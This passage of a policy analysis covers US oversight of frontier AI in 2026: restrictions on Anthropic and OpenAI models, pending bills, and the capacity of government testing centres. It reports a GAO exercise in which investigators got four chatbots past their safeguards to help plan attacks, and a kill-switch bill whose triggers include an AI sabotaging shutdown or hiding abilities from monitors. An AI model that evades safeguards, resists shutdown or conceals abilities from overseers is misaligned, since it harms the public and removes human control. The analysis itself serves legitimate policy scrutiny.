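Critics on the right worried most that nobody could find out what the rules were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's restricted launch, called the system involuntary licensing. It said that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Having no standard is worse for a company than having a secret one, which it might happen to meet, because it has to keep offering changes until somebody is satisfied.

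Some on the right wanted more regulation. A few days before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the President to make testing compulsory.

On the left, the main fear was abuse of power. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a President delaying one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which his family has invested. Outsiders would have struggled to notice such abuse, since neither the framework nor the list of GPT-5.6's first users was public.

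It is also unclear whether Commerce acted against Fable because of the jailbreak or because of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. The administration's allies deny any connection to the feud. Ball, who had worked for this administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". A written standard that applied to every developer would have protected the company, and it would also have protected the officials from this suspicion.

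Just Security instead complains that the review favours large companies. The framework's rules come from the government and the developers it chooses to consult, and a small group of trusted partners could keep early access indefinitely. One law firm was advising its clients to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection. The events of June only partly support this complaint, because the two developers that suffered were among the largest in the world. The more likely winners were the 20 or so organisations that had GPT-5.6 for 12 days while their competitors didn't.

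### The senators' letter

On 3 August five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and to three White House officials. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected that its approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and that this would drive customers to Chinese models.

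The evidence for that second claim is mixed. The senators say that the share price of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the June ban, but share prices move for many reasons. They also say that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models kept refusing to help. The government hadn't required those refusals, but the example still lends the claim some support, because Fable could return only with a filter that rejected more requests of just this kind.

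The letter asks nine questions. The most useful ones are about:

- the standards for restricting a model, and which officials apply them
- the legal authority for each kind of restriction, including any change to a model that officials request informally while an export ban is possible
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that the company can fix and from a capability that is too dangerous to release
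- what a company can do to respond, including notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal

The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner, one of the signers, belongs to the Gang of Eight as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The head of the NSA had told him what Mythos could do, but he was still asking in public who could restrict a model and on what grounds, so he evidently hadn't learned how the government would respond to the danger.

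### Published rules, deadlines and an appeal

Most of the proposed remedies would keep some power to stop a model's release but limit that power. Tillipman wants the government to publish its testing method and its definition of "covered", while keeping threat details in a classified annex. Approved outside assessors would run some of the tests, so that no single office held every unreleased model. She would put the Commerce Department's testing centre in charge of the public standard and have the NSA contribute its knowledge of threats. A civilian agency can explain its decisions more easily than a spy agency, though the centre would need more money and a basis in law. A draft House bill from June would have provided both, with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

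The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models, provided that officials disclose each use and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to override a restriction. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress could set up and fund an independent authority to test, and perhaps license, advanced models.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for steps between those two extremes. Such steps would have helped in June. If Commerce could have required a stricter filter within a few days, it might not have needed to ban anyone from using Fable.

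A deadline protects developers only if the rule also specifies what happens when officials miss it. An earlier Senate bill gave officials 90 days to review a model's safeguards and included a presumption of approval, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Hassan). Officials would have needed a reason to reject a model, whereas a presumption of denial would have let them block it by doing nothing.

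### Two bills that would give officials formal power

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained on the day of the June order that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would be broader than the one under Executive Order 14409.

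The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish on time. Officials would therefore have something close to a veto if they finished on time, but otherwise could only delay the release. Gottheimer told CBS News that he wants the government to say "This is OK" or "Make these changes" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*).

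The time limit is a good way to prevent endless review, but it creates some odd incentives. An overworked NSA might send a long list of cautious recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing its say. A developer might answer questions slowly in the hope that time runs out, unless the final rules pause the limit while officials wait for an answer. The NSA would also need enough testers, because otherwise it would lose its veto just when many companies were releasing models.

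The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that have already caused trouble. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Their press release, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes orders to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". It defines an incident as one of the following, outside structured testing:

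- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring developers to be able to take milder steps of the sort Rasser wants, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, whereas under the American AI Security Act a late answer would let the company go ahead. The company could also ask a federal appeals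 court to review the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

| Measure | What starts it | Kind of power | If officials never decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model | A chance to advise | The developer can release the model |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak | Legal ban on foreign users; de facto veto over everyone's access | The ban stays |
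| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's own preview for officials | De facto veto, used as a 12-day delay | The developer waits or takes a risk |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | A planned release or a major change | Veto with a time limit of up to 60 days | The developer can release the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident | Shutdown order, with no say over release | The system keeps running |

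Neither bill fits the Fable case very well. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have tested Fable before the launch, but it might have missed a jailbreak that another company found later. If Anthropic's new filter counted as a substantial modification, the repaired model might have needed another review of up to 60 days, more than three times as long as the actual ban. Under the Kill Switch Act, Commerce's finding probably wouldn't have counted as an incident, because it seems to have come from a security test.

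The Hugging Face break-in looks like a better case for a kill switch, but it happened during a test, and OpenAI could argue that the bill excludes events during tests. Homeland Security could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the models reached the internet. OpenAI might also argue that the bill doesn't apply to its research prototype, since it covers companies through the technology they make available to others.

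The Kill Switch Act would not cover the hypothetical substation model described earlier, because that model has attacked only a simulation. Gottheimer's bill might not cover it either while only the developer's staff can use it. Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering it, but only if the Secretary of Commerce could convince a court that the danger was imminent.

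## Whether overseers can judge what they are told

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. Yet a person close to the company said Anthropic had tested the model with the government before release and received its approval, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic and the government then disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak.

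A tester could have largely settled this by running the jailbreak on Fable, giving the same code to several other models and comparing the results. An official who can't arrange such a test has to trust either the company or whoever sent the tip.

### What it takes to check a finding

In the invented substation example, the model took control of the protective relays in 3 of its first 20 attempts. To check that result, officials would need people who could repeat the test, including someone who understands relays and someone who knows how to get a language model to perform as well as it can.

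Overseers would also need the model itself, preferably without the safeguards that could hide an ability. The Next Web reports that developers often weaken the safeguards on the versions they give the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Repeating a test takes computing power, because a single attempt can run for hours and a few attempts prove little. If the model succeeds 15 per cent of the time, an agency that makes ten attempts has about a one-in-five chance (0.85¹⁰) of seeing no success. It might then wrongly conclude that the company exaggerated. With 30 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls below 1 per cent.

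The score alone isn't enough either. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that if an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way. In the relay test, the model might have succeeded only because the simulation had a password that no real utility would use. Officials could discover this from the full record of the attempts, but not from a statement that the model succeeded three times.

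Security clearance requirements can keep the people best able to judge the evidence from seeing it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so even a model's developers may not learn how it scored if they lack clearances. The engineer who knows most about relays may work for a utility and also lack a clearance.

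Finally, the model may change while testers work. An agency that takes two months to check a finding may describe a version the company has already replaced.

### What a demonstration leaves out

After the closed demonstration in which Mythos withdrew money from a banking system, Garbarino also said that most of his colleagues in Congress don't understand the subject.

The members probably learned something from the demonstration, since watching a model rob a bank is more memorable than reading a score. But they can't have learned from it how often the model fails. If a model succeeds at a task only 5 per cent of the time, a developer that makes 20 attempts in advance has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, which it can record and show to visitors. The members would also need to know whether the system resembled a real bank's, how much help the model had, and whether a cheaper model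 could have done the same. Anthropic may have had good answers to these questions, but a member has to know enough to ask them.

A developer that wanted to reassure legislators could choose its examples just as carefully. It could show them ten dangerous requests that the model refuses and leave out one that it answers.

Even experts' summaries have a similar problem. Senator Warner's account of how Mythos did against classified systems, which he attributed to the head of the NSA, was much more alarming than the one an official gave Finley. Many people at the NSA know the difference between finding a vulnerability and breaking in, but either that distinction was lost between the test and the hearing or the two accounts described different results.

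### A testing centre with $10 million

The main American office for checking developers' claims is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, called CAISI until autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release since 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

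Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the agency's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend.

The centre's agreements with companies are a bigger weakness than its staff. Companies can withdraw at any time, and the centre can't demand a model or block its release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) adds that no law establishes the centre, so an administration can easily reshape it.

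The White House did so repeatedly in 2026. In April it removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Officials later had the centre delete its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre still wasn't publishing in November.

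The centre also had little influence on the decisions of June. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested the restricted Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and that its head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly knew what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Those who made it seem to have given little weight to the people in government who could judge the evidence.

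By November, Fall had resigned. The centre had no permanent head, and the director of its parent institute was also running the centre. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Closer to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are uncertain.

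Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a wider attempt to treat model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch can decide in secret. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, fits his description fairly well. The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

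Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is reasonable given the events of June, when the centre was formally part of the Commerce Department but had little say even in Commerce's own decision. It had also lost much of its independence before anyone reported the new arrangement, because White House officials had replaced its head and stopped its reports.

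Both could be right, since the centre might gain the President's attention but lose the freedom to tell him something unwelcome. The end of publication makes this hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials later claimed. If the centre had to send Congress the same findings it sends the White House, changing them quietly would be much harder.

### What Britain's institute finds

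The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more money than CAISI. In July, Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press later described CAISI's budget as about an eighth of UK AISI's. If CAISI's budget is $10 million, these ratios put UK AISI's between just under $60 million and about $80 million.

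UK AISI can't regulate developers either, but it has used its access to find flaws in their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that government testers can add to a developer's own work. It doesn't show that UK AISI told British officials anything a developer had kept from them. The developers may already have known about some of the flaws, and the cards don't cover UK AISI's private advice to ministers. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies or the government kept out of the cards.

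The British institute also seems to have more influence over its own government. It works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. So a testing body can be close to political leaders and intelligence agencies and still do useful technical work. In the American case, critics are worried because the centre moved closer to the White House after it had stopped publishing.

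### The case for $84 million a year

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Congress to give the US centre at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and frontier developers directly. That sum is more than eight times the centre's present budget and slightly more than the higher estimate of UK AISI's. The draft House bill from June would have provided a little more than $84 million.

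IFP starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon do most of the research that improves AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the government to help build the means to control how fast this happens. IFP thinks the danger is uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps in ability as large as the one Mythos made would come every week or even every day, leaving officials very little time to judge each one.

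IFP writes that policymakers are currently "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" these changes and need more evidence than open letters and companies' private studies. For example, IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest the Mythos models began a new, faster trend in AI progress, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A government that relied on Anthropic's figures could overreact, but if it relied only on tests of released models, it could miss what was happening inside the company. Officials need their own testers to work out why the two results differ.

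IFP wants the centre to use the money to check developers' reports, write guidelines for managing rapid progress, and help develop ways for countries to verify each other's promises about AI. IFP favours measures that would be worth having even if AI progress never accelerated as feared, and better testing of models for hacking or biological risks clearly meets that standard.

In June the centre had capable people, but nobody had to consult them, so more money wouldn't have solved the problem. The direct advisory role might have helped more. IFP also asks the White House to give each agency clear responsibilities. Some administration officials already thought that Executive Order 14409 had assigned the centre's work to a new group.

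### How Congress tested four chatbots

Most of Garbarino's colleagues don't need to become AI experts, because Congress employs its own investigators. Senator Maggie Hassan, for example, was free to ask the Government Accountability Office how terrorists might use commercial chatbots, whereas Senator Rockefeller couldn't ask his staff about the surveillance programme in 2003.

GAO had studied generative AI before, mainly by talking to the companies. It interviewed eight developers for a 2024 assessment and warned that developers "may not advertise" their models' limitations, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. In 2026 its investigators instead tested the chatbots covertly.

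The investigators chose the four platforms from survey and web traffic data, and randomly assigned two to the bombing scenario and two to the attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. According to MeriTalk, they assembled plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked them through research, visits to possible targets and interviews with experts.

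The chatbots suggested methods and specific places. GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer in the agency's video that experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and an attack on the grid would have some effect. But one plan suggested a date with no event at the target, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Investigators didn't test every instruction.

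The companies had several objections:

- Anthropic said that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with a baseline, such as ordinary web searches, so it couldn't measure how much they helped.
- OpenAI said the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. It also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, though GAO didn't verify this.
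- Google said that the tests involved earlier models.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates different accounts differently, and that GAO's paid American accounts belonged to a lower-risk group.

Anthropic's objection is the best one. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO had no second team working from web searches alone, so its comparison is only an estimate. GAO replied that measuring the speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. It also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms.

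These objections don't undermine the main finding, because a few successes are enough to show that people can get past the safeguards. One company told GAO that the model had refused about a third of more than 300 prompts, given harmless answers to another third, and steered the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh accepted that this was almost a demonstration of the safeguards working, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

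The covert method also showed how the companies behaved when they didn't know officials were testing them. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. The companies probably wouldn't have mentioned any of this in a briefing.

GAO's work will also reach the legislators who can act on it. Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She plans an early hearing on AI and may propose requiring more rigorous safety testing, according to FedScoop. GAO staff can brief members and help them with legislative proposals, so a member who doesn't understand a developer's test can ask them about it.

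The same method wouldn't work on a model that only a company's employees can use, because investigators can't sign up for it under a false name. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. GAO is also slow. Its report became public more than five months after the tests, and by then OpenAI could point to a newer model. For confidential reports, Congress would do better to give a few cleared GAO specialists the right to read CAISSI's results and the records behind them. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the tests without building their own laboratory.

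### Whether outside evaluators could replace government staff

Private evaluators can already do much of this work. They can often pay more than the government and hire faster, and a specialist firm may know more about one danger than any agency does. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks meant to help agencies judge models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted the use of independent evaluators.

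Developers often control their arrangements with evaluators. They can limit what evaluators see and stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access for its next study. METR had to accept written answers that companies' lawyers had reviewed. Embedded evaluators would see more, but only if the developer couldn't remove them for asking awkward questions.

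Congress could fix much of this. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators and pay them from it. The law could also guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models. But the public body would need technical judgment to tell which evaluators were good.

Clearances are harder to delegate because the government decides who gets them. An evaluator without a clearance can't use the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409, and officials can't tell it which weaknesses foreign hackers already know about. If only a few firms have clearances, officials could favour those whose conclusions they like, and uncleared critics couldn't examine the evidence.

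Outside evaluators can usefully run tests, but they can't fully replace government staff. An official who can't tell whether a developer's relay test was realistic will have the same trouble with an evaluator's test. Somebody in government also has to connect the result with facts that neither the developer nor the evaluator has, such as which utilities use the vulnerable relays and whether a hostile state is already trying to break into them.
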